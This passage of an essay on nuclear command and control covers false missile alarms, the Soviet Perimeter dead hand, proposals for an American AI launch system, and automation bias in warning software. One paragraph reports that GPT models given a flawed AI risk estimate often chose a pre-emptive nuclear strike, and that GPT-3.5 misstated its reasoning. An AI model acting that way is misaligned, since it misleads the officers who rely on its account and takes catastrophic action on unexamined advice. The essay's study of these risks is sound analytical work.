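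The worker who sent Hawaii's false missile alert did not need anybody else's approval. His agency also had no plan for withdrawing a false alert, and it took almost 40 minutes to issue a proper correction. Fung and Berman (2018) reported in *Hawaii's false missile alert sent by a worker who thought an attack* that a state inquiry found the same employee had confused drills with real events at least twice before. But he refused to cooperate with federal investigators, so they could not question him about what he had believed.

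The mistake caused panic but could not have launched a missile, because the public alert system had no control over nuclear weapons. The military also had its own sensors, which showed no attack. The worker had only a contradictory recording to go on and did not need a colleague's agreement before acting. Unlike the supposed secret tests of launch crews, this drill was labelled as an exercise, but one participant still believed it was real.

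### Stanislav Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The officer in command, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was an engineer who knew the system well. The computer reported an American missile launch, then several more over the next few minutes. Most accounts give five in all, although the Museum of Lost's *Stanislav Petrov*, an online profile, gives six. The system rated the warning at its highest level of reliability.

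Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm and later gave several reasons. He had learned to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since a handful would invite retaliation without destroying the forces that could carry it out. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Operators watching the satellite images could not see any missiles, and the ground radars had not detected any, though it was too early for them to confirm or rule out an attack. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even.

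No missiles arrived. Investigators concluded that the satellite's sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust. Most of the details come from interviews Petrov gave years later, but a senior Soviet general, Yury Votintsev, confirmed the incident in the 1990s.

If Petrov had reported a real attack, the warning would have gone to the senior military command and, if they believed it, to Andropov. Petrov thought that "nobody would have said a word against it". Relations with the United States were very tense, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. A CIA study of Soviet doctrine concluded that the Soviet Union planned for launch on warning and strongly preferred to strike first if it thought a nuclear attack was coming. Bruce Blair considered the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear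 war.

But Petrov could not launch anything, and neither could the officers he reported to. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that its leaders would never have acted on one warning system alone, and would have needed confirmation from radars and other sources. Russia had an obvious interest in saying this, but the missiles' flight time partly supports it. Missiles from the United States take about half an hour to arrive, so the radars would have had a chance to contradict the satellites before impact. The generals could also have asked why the Americans had fired so few missiles. If the warning had been passed up, it therefore seems more likely that Moscow would have had a terrifying quarter of an hour than that it would have launched. Still, if Soviet forces had gone on alert then, American officers would have had to decide what the alert meant.

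### Vasily Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, the B-59, to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow, and its crew did not know that the explosions were only signals. According to one officer on board, the exhausted captain thought that war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on the submarine, helped to calm him.

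Other Soviet submariners doubted that the captain gave such an order. In Arkhipov's own account, the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it. Arkhipov is a steadying influence in every version, but the versions differ on how near the crew came to firing.

### What people added

In several of these cases, people knew things the sensors could not detect. Petrov, for example, had an idea of what a first strike would look like. He also resisted automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately.

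A less famous officer did something similar on 3 October 1979, five weeks before the NORAD alarm. A radar on the American west coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land in the sea off Oregon. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer should technically have called a conference that included Brzezinski and Brown. He considered it, but no second radar confirmed the launch and he held off. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. A computer programmed to follow the rule would have called the conference.

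This kind of judgement depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose that on a quiet night the chance of a nuclear attack is one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000. Even if the sensors never miss a real attack, an alarm is then about 100 times more likely to be false than true, and a sceptical officer will nearly always be right. If the chance of an attack rises to one in 100 during a severe crisis, the same alarm is about ten times more likely to be true than false. An officer who reasons perfectly will then believe it, which will make things worse on the rare occasions when it is false.

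Skepticism in peacetime is therefore only partly reassuring, because a crisis is when people are least likely to dismiss a false alarm and their leaders are most likely to act on it.

People have caused false alarms as well as corrected them. In Hawaii, someone included the words "this is not a drill" in a drill, and someone else acted on them. Lax procedures probably contributed to a simulated attack appearing on NORAD's screens in 1979.

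### Did the system hold?

Brown thought the November alarm was good news overall. He told Carter that people had acted responsibly and that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about June 1980, writing that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war. They described three levels of conference between a warning and a presidential decision, and counted how often officers reached each one.

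| Conference | Purpose | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Explain unusual sensor readings or changes to the sensors | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Judge whether a detected launch threatens North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Bring in senior officers and protect forces | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | Bring in the president | 0 | 0 |

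Of 147 possible threats in eighteen months, officers took four incidents to the second level, a threat assessment conference, and none to the third. (GAO counts a fifth such conference, on 6 June 1980, when NORAD reproduced the chip failure.) These figures make the handling of false alarms look much less dependent on one heroic officer, since any one officer's mistake would still have had to get past several more checks.

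Scott Sagan, the political scientist who warned against reading too much into the missing Okinawa records, was less impressed. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he applied the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to nuclear weapons. Perrow argued that some systems are so complicated, and their parts so closely linked, that small failures will eventually combine in ways nobody planned for. Adding safety devices does not always help, because each one makes the system more complicated. For example, NORAD constantly sent test messages to make sure that a real warning would get through, and in June 1980 those messages carried false alarms.

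Sagan also asked what would have happened if the same alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. In March 1980, only four months after the November alarm, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared at first to be heading for the United States. If those launches had happened during the November alarm, officers who checked the satellites would have found real missiles. The checks work best when their failures are independent, but a crisis can make several fail together.

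Sagan also criticised how officials learned from false alarms. He thought they would rather blame a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape than admit that the organisation had designed its system badly. The evidence is mixed. After 1979 the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test centre, so that nobody would need to run simulated attacks on the live computers. After June 1980 NORAD changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings. These were sensible repairs to the design, although each fixed a fault that had already caused an alarm. Brown told Carter to expect another false alert from some unrelated fault.

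The claim that the system held also covers only the American side. Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert in response. A defence official could only hope that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

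### The cases we don't see

A list of near misses includes only incidents that did not lead to nuclear war, so everyone on it either made a tolerable decision or was lucky. The cases of Petrov and Arkhipov therefore do not show that most officers would have done the same. Petrov himself thought that his colleagues, career soldiers trained to follow orders, might have reported an attack.

Secrecy and storytelling distort the list further. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD's equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of this before June 1980. An officer who dismissed a faulty message would not become famous. Dramatic stories are more likely to survive, and some, like the Okinawa account, prove less dramatic when examined. Miles points out that so few cases are known that reinterpreting one can change the whole picture. The list is therefore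 biased in both directions, because it omits a great many uneventful successes as well as disasters.

The long absence of accidental nuclear war is limited evidence of safety. If the annual risk has been constant since the United States began using missile-warning radars around 1960, then sixty-five years without an accidental war rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a risk above about 4.5 per cent a year. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of going that long without an accidental war would be about half.

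Officers have shown many times that they can dismiss a false warning, but they have never had to recognise a real attack, so the record is evidence about only one kind of mistake. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion in the command posts even after everyone had agreed that the June 1980 data were wrong, and wondered whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began with a burst of false data. An enemy who knew how often American officers dismissed strange warnings might try to exploit the habit.

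## Should a machine be allowed to launch?

Retaliation can fail because officers dismiss a real attack as a false alarm, or because the first missiles kill everyone with the authority to order a reply. Soviet leaders worried about the second failure in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand*, described this fear of "decapitation" in an interview with Daily Kos (2009).

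A dead hand is a system that launches nuclear weapons, or passes on the authority to launch them, if the leadership is dead or out of contact. The Soviet Union built one called Perimeter.

### How Perimeter worked

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired forty minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. The first was a rocket built to broadcast orders. In flight, it sent a launch order to an SS-18 nuclear missile, which then left its silo and headed for a test area in Kamchatka. Blair (1993) made the purpose of the test public in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated the system.

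*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference work on the Russian arsenal, gives the fullest description of how Soviet forces could retaliate without a direct order from the national leader. Three conditions had to be met. The leader had to have given permission in advance, probably early in a crisis. Equipment had to confirm that contact with the leader was lost. Detectors also had to record nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, from seismic signals and other effects such as radiation and air pressure. A central or reserve command centre could then launch using its own codes.

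Perimeter was built to deliver that order if the normal links were gone. Its command rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the unlocking codes. Missiles in silos could then fire without any action by their crews. Whatever human role remained at the top of the chain, Perimeter could bypass the launch crews, which is roughly what the engineer in *WarGames* wanted.

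Accounts differ on who made the final decision. In Blair's 1993 version, a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures", but the equipment itself assembled and sent the launch order. According to the reference chapter, designers planned a fully automatic version. A leader who saw the first signs of an attack could have switched it on, and the command rockets would have launched after a set time unless somebody sent a stop order. That would have put a human on the loop. The planners rejected this version because the countdown might be impossible to stop, and by all indications they never deployed it. A person still has to order the command rockets to launch.

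ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* similarly reports, based on an investigation by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, that authority passed to officers underground once the sensors had detected an attack and the system had failed to reach the leadership. Reiner and Wehsener (2019) also write in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* that humans were to be fully involved.

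These accounts are less independent than they look. The chapter warns that almost no information about the Russian command system is public, and it relies heavily on a later book by Blair and on the writings of Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter and was also one of Thompson's sources. Still, Yarynich is a good witness because he worked on the system, and the officers probably did have the final say. They may be the same people as Blair's "small team". An officer who knew that nuclear weapons had exploded around him and that Moscow was silent could formally have chosen not to launch, but he would have known that his superiors had put him there to launch.

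The Soviet command system also used machines to make it harder for the leader to start a nuclear war alone. In normal operation, the leader could not send the launch codes until the early-warning system had generated a "missile attack" signal. There would be no such signal before a first strike, so staff at the central command post would have had to create one by hand, on the orders of both the leader and the defence minister.

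### Why keep a deterrent secret?

Perimeter, like the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, could deter only people who knew about it. But the Soviet Union never announced it, and no longer existed when Blair's article appeared.

*The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes Thompson, who gave three reasons why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. They were secretive by habit, they feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and "they also built the system to deter themselves". A leader who thinks he must fire before he dies has a strong motive to act on the first warning, even a doubtful one. If he knows that his forces will retaliate without him, he can wait to see whether the missiles are real. Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders even if no American knew about it.

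This is a plausible answer to the puzzle, but there is little evidence that Perimeter made anyone more willing to wait. Soviet doctrine kept launch on warning as one of its main options. Perimeter protected the order to retaliate, but waiting still risked losing the missiles. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that by the time Perimeter was activated, Russia would be able to fire only the missiles that had survived the first strike.

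In the same interview, translated in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, Yesin said that Perimeter was working and had even been improved. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that the serving commander of the missile forces had said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty". A retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, claimed instead that Russia took it off duty in 1995 at American insistence, and that it made its decisions independently. The two senior officers were better placed to know, although both had an interest in making Americans believe in the system. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin told officials that year to go on upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today". So some form of Perimeter probably still exists. Yesin did not mention the sensors, and it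 is not publicly known whether they are connected.

The United States also had the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a set of rockets that could broadcast launch orders. Reiner and Wehsener write that the country never built these rockets into a dead hand because it feared accidents. Blair thought predelegation served the same purpose with less technology.

### The case for an American dead hand

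Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that presidents were running out of time to respond to a nuclear attack. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut this to half an hour or less, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six minutes. New Russian cruise missiles are also hard for radar to detect. If an enemy believed it could strike before the president could respond, deterrence might fail.

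They proposed that the president choose responses in advance. Artificial intelligence would detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces to carry out that response. They pointed out that this would go well beyond Perimeter, since the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming attack. "Dead hand" is a slightly misleading name for the American system, because it could launch before anything had landed and while the president was still alive, whereas Perimeter was meant to wait for nuclear explosions and for silence from the leadership.

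Lowther and McGiffin did not insist on this solution. They listed three others:

- building forces that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains
- striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming
- placing American missiles close to Russia and China, so that their leaders had equally little time and might agree to arms control

They also conceded that AI had many failures. A program can learn the board game Go by playing it over and over, but it has no comparable way to learn nuclear war.

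The proposal got a hostile reception. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) noted its "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. O'Brien (2019) gave the most detailed reply in *Whither Skynet?* and thought that the threat was mostly old. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which ride a missile into space and then manoeuvre down through the atmosphere, are slower over long distances than ordinary missiles, so they give a president more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can't reach Strategic Command's headquarters, which is inland, in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines have been able to threaten Washington for decades. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, so they would survive a surprise attack on the capital.

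O'Brien also doubted that a machine could handle the data. In Go, the position of every stone is certain, but in a crisis an enemy would feed false information to American sensors, and in a war it would destroy some of them. He preferred cheaper remedies: mobile command posts, letters of last resort for submarines, and mid-air refuelling for the president's plane, which would give the president extra hours.

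His last objection was moral. He quoted a rule from a 1970s IBM training document, that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. The rule applies less clearly to the American proposal, because the president would choose the responses and turn the system on, and would be responsible for both. But the president would be accountable for a decision made months before the launch, about an attack that nobody had yet seen. A British prime minister who writes a letter of last resort is in a similar position, except that a naval officer reads the letter and can notice if something is wrong.

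Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He wrote that people expected AI to be perfect but did not expect the same of humans. He argued that the country had avoided nuclear mistakes through several layers of protection and could put layers around AI too.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes a layered launch system. After an election, the new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up detection and, if an attack came, show the president the chosen response that fitted it best. In automatic mode, it would select that response and authorise the launch itself. The president would normally leave the system in manual mode, but could switch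 it to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary. At each step, several algorithms of different designs would have to produce the same result, and if they didn't, people would step in.

The manual mode is the better part of this proposal. Presidents rarely practise for a nuclear attack, and thinking about it in peacetime would probably help them, with or without AI.

The safeguards on the automatic mode are weaker than they sound. Algorithms of different designs may make different mistakes, but they can still all rely on the same bad data. During the false alarm of November 1979, programs using the data on NORAD's screens could all have reported a real attack. Calling in people when the algorithms give different results also brings back the delay the system is supposed to remove. The president would switch to automatic in a crisis, when an enemy has most reason to attack the sensors and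 a false alarm is hardest to recognise.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

A dead hand deters an enemy only if the enemy believes in it. In three survey experiments in Britain, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether people take an automated nuclear threat more seriously than an ordinary one. The automated threat they tested was much more aggressive than Perimeter's.

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, which Britain has a treaty obligation to defend. Everyone first read an ambiguous warning, in which Putin told NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read an explicit version, in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had used either.

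In half of the explicit versions, Putin would make the final decision himself. In the other half, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on.

The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 British adults. After the ambiguous warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after the explicit threats. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

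On average, people put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when a computer would launch than when Putin would decide. With the automated threat, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent without it.

The wording may have contributed to this result, because the automated version stated that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision", which rules out any override. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart about Putin for a second study of about 1,060 adults in February 2024. They kept the milder wording for a third study, of 117 members of parliament, in October 2024. Because there were so few MPs, each read both explicit versions, in random order.

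| Effect of automating an explicit threat | Study 1: 800 adults | Study 2: about 1,060 adults | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1 against 38.5 per cent) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Slightly lower, but could be chance | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2 against 26.3 per cent) |

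The results do not fit together well. In theory, automation makes a threat more believable, and people back down because they believe it. The first study fits the theory. In the second, people found the automated threat more believable but were not clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not find the threat more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought an unprecedented threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. Both are reasonable guesses, but the experiment tested neither. Nine per cent of 117 is only about ten people. The MPs could also compare the two versions directly, which may have made some feel they ought to give different answers, although earlier research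 suggests this problem is usually small.

### Backlash

Threats can also provoke their targets. In the first study, both kinds of explicit threat made people see Russia as more dangerous than the ambiguous warning did. More people wanted a significant rise in defence spending, and fewer supported nuclear disarmament. Automation did not measurably increase this backlash, perhaps because alarm was already close to its maximum.

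Whether automation appears to have large downsides therefore depends on what it is compared with. The published version, *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), moves the ambiguous threat to an appendix, compares only the two explicit ones, and concludes that the downsides for the country making the threat are somewhat smaller than expected. The 2025 draft noted that leaders are often reluctant to make explicit threats, so an ambiguous one may be the more realistic alternative. A leader who went from vague warnings to announcing a launch computer would face the full backlash.

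*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), written for a general audience, says that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down". That is accurate for the first study, but each of the other two supports only one of the two claims. The research paper calls the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". It also notes that the MPs' answers on credibility suggest only limited incentives to automate, since politicians influence policy more directly than the public does.

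### What a described threat leaves out

The scenario told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the launch computer existed, but a real government would have to persuade its enemy. In the game of chicken, the other driver can see the steering wheel fly out of the window. Software is much harder to see, and a leader could announce that the system was on while secretly leaving it off, or switch it off an hour later. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this and suggest that a country might demonstrate its system in a test. Perimeter's history suggests that a test may not be convincing, since American intelligence watched the 1984 test and at first saw nothing remarkable about it.

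The surveys also recorded what people thought they would support when they faced no risk and had no allies or advisers to persuade. As with wargames, the differences between versions are more trustworthy than the absolute levels. The surveys do not show that an automated Russian threat would in reality succeed against 20 per cent of the British public, or raise the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points.

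More importantly for the dead-hand debate, the aggressor in the scenario threatens to use nuclear weapons first, in response to conventional force. People had good reason to doubt that Putin would do this himself, so automation had a lot of room to make the threat more credible. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is more credible to begin with. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about how much extra deterrence the United States would gain from the system that Lowther and McGiffin want.

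### Ninety per cent or a hundred

Suppose that an enemy sees a 90 per cent chance of retaliation when people control the launch, and that a machine would raise this to nearly 100 per cent. Under the threshold formula for the two-move game, a 1 per cent chance is already enough to deter an enemy that would be left in peace if it did not attack. The machine would make a difference only against an enemy that needs a chance above 90 per cent to be deterred.

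With the earlier scores, a gain of 1 from an unanswered attack and a loss of 99 from retaliation, such an enemy must expect to lose at least 89 by holding back. This would be true of a government that was at least 89 per cent sure of suffering a strike scored as a loss of 100. If it were more than 99 per cent sure, even certain retaliation would not stop it. The machine would therefore deter only governments that were between 89 and 99 per cent sure they were about to be attacked. Hearing that the other side had just switched its missiles to automatic could easily remove their remaining doubt.

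To compare this gain with the risk of accidents, assume the following, all of it invented for illustration:

- While people control the launch, the chance of a deliberate all-out attack is 1 in 1,000 a year.
- The machine would prevent one in ten of those attacks.
- It would add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a mistaken launch, on top of any risk that people already pose.
- A mistaken launch would do as much harm as a deliberate attack, because the other side would fire back.

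The machine then removes a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Over fifty years, the chance of nuclear war from these causes rises from about 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

The answer changes from no to yes when the yearly chance of a mistaken launch that the machine adds is smaller than the yearly chance of attack multiplied by the share of attacks it prevents.

| Yearly chance of attack under human control | Share of attacks prevented | The machine is worth having if it adds a yearly risk below |
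|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 per cent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 per cent | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | Half | 1 in 200 |

If a mistaken launch did only half as much harm as an attack, each limit in the last column would double.

These limits are demanding, judging by the record of false alarms. American officers had to judge about 98 possible threats a year in 1979 and early 1980. If a machine judged that many by itself, it could wrongly launch on no more than about one in a million of them to keep the risk of a wrongful launch below 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody could demonstrate such a low error rate in advance, because tests contain only the faults and tricks that somebody has thought of. A system that waited for nuclear explosions at home before launching would face far fewer false triggers, so it could meet the limit much more easily.

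The case for automation is stronger for a country whose leaders and communications an enemy could destroy at the start of a war. If its chance of retaliating is only 10 per cent, a dead hand might deter most of the governments that would otherwise attack. The ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI* included the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. But a vulnerable country can get most of the benefit while leaving the final decision to a person. If sensors and officers in a bunker raise the chance of retaliation from 10 to 90 per cent, full automation adds only the last 10 percentage points. Soviet planners rejected the automatic version of Perimeter for roughly this reason.

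Lowther's point about human error could reverse the verdict. If a machine made fewer mistaken launches than people do, it would be worth having even if it deterred nobody. A dead hand might prevent mistaken launches indirectly, if leaders who trusted it stopped planning to launch on warning. That argument supports a system that waits for explosions, as Perimeter did, but not one that launches when it detects incoming missiles, which would automate launch on warning instead of replacing it.

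## Does a human still decide when AI supplies the picture?

A president cannot see incoming missiles and has to rely on officers and their screens. Even if no machine can give the launch order, software can filter the signals that reach those screens, estimate the threat they indicate and suggest responses. The president could still reject a suggestion, but might have little basis for doing so.

In a 2025 pledge quoted by Hays, Strategic Command promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision, which covers the information as well as the order. In the same statement, it said that AI will "enable and accelerate human decision-making". These aims can conflict, because having a person check the information slows the decision.

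### What the military uses and what it plans

Experts disagree about whether AI is already part of American NC3, partly because they define AI differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of thirty specialists, reports that "classic" AI, meaning software that follows rules written by programmers, already combines data from several command centres for early warning. A few months later, Shanahan (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems.

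Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, may have been thinking of newer systems that learn from data. But even then, his claim is hard to reconcile with Strategic Command's statement, in which the command asks for data scientists and looks forward to adopting machine learning in "the nuclear systems architecture".

Pathfinder, at NORAD, is the clearest example of a newer system in use. According to Mishra and Reiner, it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to stay in separate systems, and operators can now assess threats faster. Mishra and Reiner also list software that predicts equipment failures, searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers and scans diplomatic messages for signs of rising tension. For several of these, it is hard to tell whether the military has fielded them or merely could.

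Other projects are still plans or prototypes. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, in a call for bids that closed in September 2026 (*Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*), asked companies for software to combine satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports on missile threats. It wanted new data to reach the display within five seconds. The software's alerts could go to human analysts or feed automated processes.

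*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing software in 2024 that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. The Air Force also wants a single AI interface for Minuteman maintenance data, which it now keeps in about 60 unconnected systems, according to *Why the US Air Force wants AI* (TechRadar, August 2026).

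Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although some work continued on the cybersecurity of NC3. Two months later Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, listed AI among the things the Pentagon was integrating as it modernised its nuclear forces (Salem, *STRATCOM*). Old equipment limits how fast the Pentagon can integrate AI. NC3 systems used floppy disks until 2019, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that much of the network still can't support modern AI.

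AI has spread faster elsewhere in the armed forces. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) counts 378 reported uses across the Defense Department. One is Maven, which finds objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. A newer tool is meant to give commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

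Shanahan worries that such systems will influence nuclear decisions without anyone noticing. An analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports about Russian submarines, and a colleague might copy the summary into a briefing. When the president heard the conclusion, perhaps nobody in the room would know that software had written part of it. A rule that kept AI out of NC3 would not prevent this.

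### How software can shape the decision

If software had merged the sensor data into one picture before anyone saw it during the false alarm of November 1979, officers might have had nothing to compare with NORAD's screens. The practice of waiting for both satellite and radar data would also be a weaker check if officers saw only a combined confidence score. DIU asked for software that shows its reasoning and the sources of its data, which would help if officers had time to examine them.

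Weiner's and Slovic's surveys found that people's choices depend partly on which options they see, so software that drew up or ranked the options could also sway the president's choice of response without anybody intending it. Human planners can do the same, but a president can ask them why an option is missing.

Supporters of AI usually emphasise the time it could save. The longer officers take to work out what is happening, the less time the president has to decide. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports a January 2025 debate in which Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that faster analysis would "expand the decision space" for the person who decides.

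On Blair's schedule, warning teams report three minutes after satellites detect the missiles, so instant analysis would save at most three minutes. If the president got all three, the time to decide would rise from about seven minutes to about ten. But software cannot make the missiles visible to ground radars any sooner than about minute ten, so the president would have only the satellite report during the extra minutes.

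The president might not get any of the time saved. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that rapid analysis would encourage rapid decisions and speed up the whole conflict. They also pointed out other ways to gain time. For example, a president willing to ride out an attack gains far more than three minutes without new software.

After the president decides, AI could help deliver the order. Workshop participants suggested using it to check senders' identities and to keep forces working when communications fail. Mistakes in checking identities would affect both halves of the always/never dilemma. A program that rejected a genuine order would block an authorised launch, and one that accepted a forged order could help cause an unauthorised launch.

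### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine, which Petrov resisted in 1983. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine that is right, perhaps because it failed once before or because they dislike taking advice from software. Training against one of these mistakes can make the other more likely.

For the undergraduate thesis *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao put 113 participants in a situation rather like Petrov's. They read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. For each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

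One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI model trained on military data, although Tao had manipulated its results. During the four practice crises, the assessment was consistently reliable for one of these two groups, while the other group saw an absurdly high estimate in one crisis.

In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Among people who had always found the AI reliable, 31.4 per cent launched a strike, compared with 8.8 per cent of people without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen it fail.

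These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, with 11, 3 and 4 launches respectively. The main result therefore depends on about eight extra people launching. The size of the effect is uncertain, and Tao tested it in only one crisis. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no relevant expertise.

The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a human. Tao acknowledges that people might defer to any confident adviser with a good record, in which case the problem is not specific to machines.

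The AI's four earlier successes gave people some reason to trust it, but they were weak evidence. An adviser who is wrong one time in five will get four cases in a row right about 41 per cent of the time. The AI also had no secret information, because it used the same 25 indicators that people could read for themselves. Across all five crises, people tended to launch once they put the risk at about 61 per cent, so anyone who accepted the AI's estimate of 67 per cent would have been just over that threshold.

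Tao gave the same survey to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each per condition. Without the AI assessment, neither model ever launched in the fifth crisis. With a reliable assessment, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the assessment and wrote that the indicators looked dangerous. That cannot have been the whole reason, because it never launched when it had only the indicators.

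Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. They illustrate how one program's mistake could spread to another. If a second model takes its conclusion from the first one's warning but attributes it to the sensor data, an officer may think that the two systems reached the same conclusion independently.

Real commanders could be less prone to automation bias than Tao's volunteers, because they know the subject and would presumably think harder about a real war. But they could also be more prone to it, because they would be under much greater stress, the system might analyse thousands of indicators instead of 25, and it might have been right for years. The Federation of American Scientists adds that people who depend on a machine can lose the skill to work without it, so they may panic if it fails. Researchers have found automation bias in aviation,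 medicine and military command, so some would probably occur in NC3 too.

Seeing the AI fail in practice brought the launch rate back to about that of people without AI. Tao recommends simulated failures as training, which seems sensible and cheap. But the AI was misleading in the only crisis that tested this, so ignoring it was right, and the experiment cannot show whether the same people would also have ignored a correct warning. A fair test would include both misleading and correct warnings, since officers who had simply learned to distrust the machine would be safer during a false alarm but worse at recognising an attack.

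### Patriot and Minab

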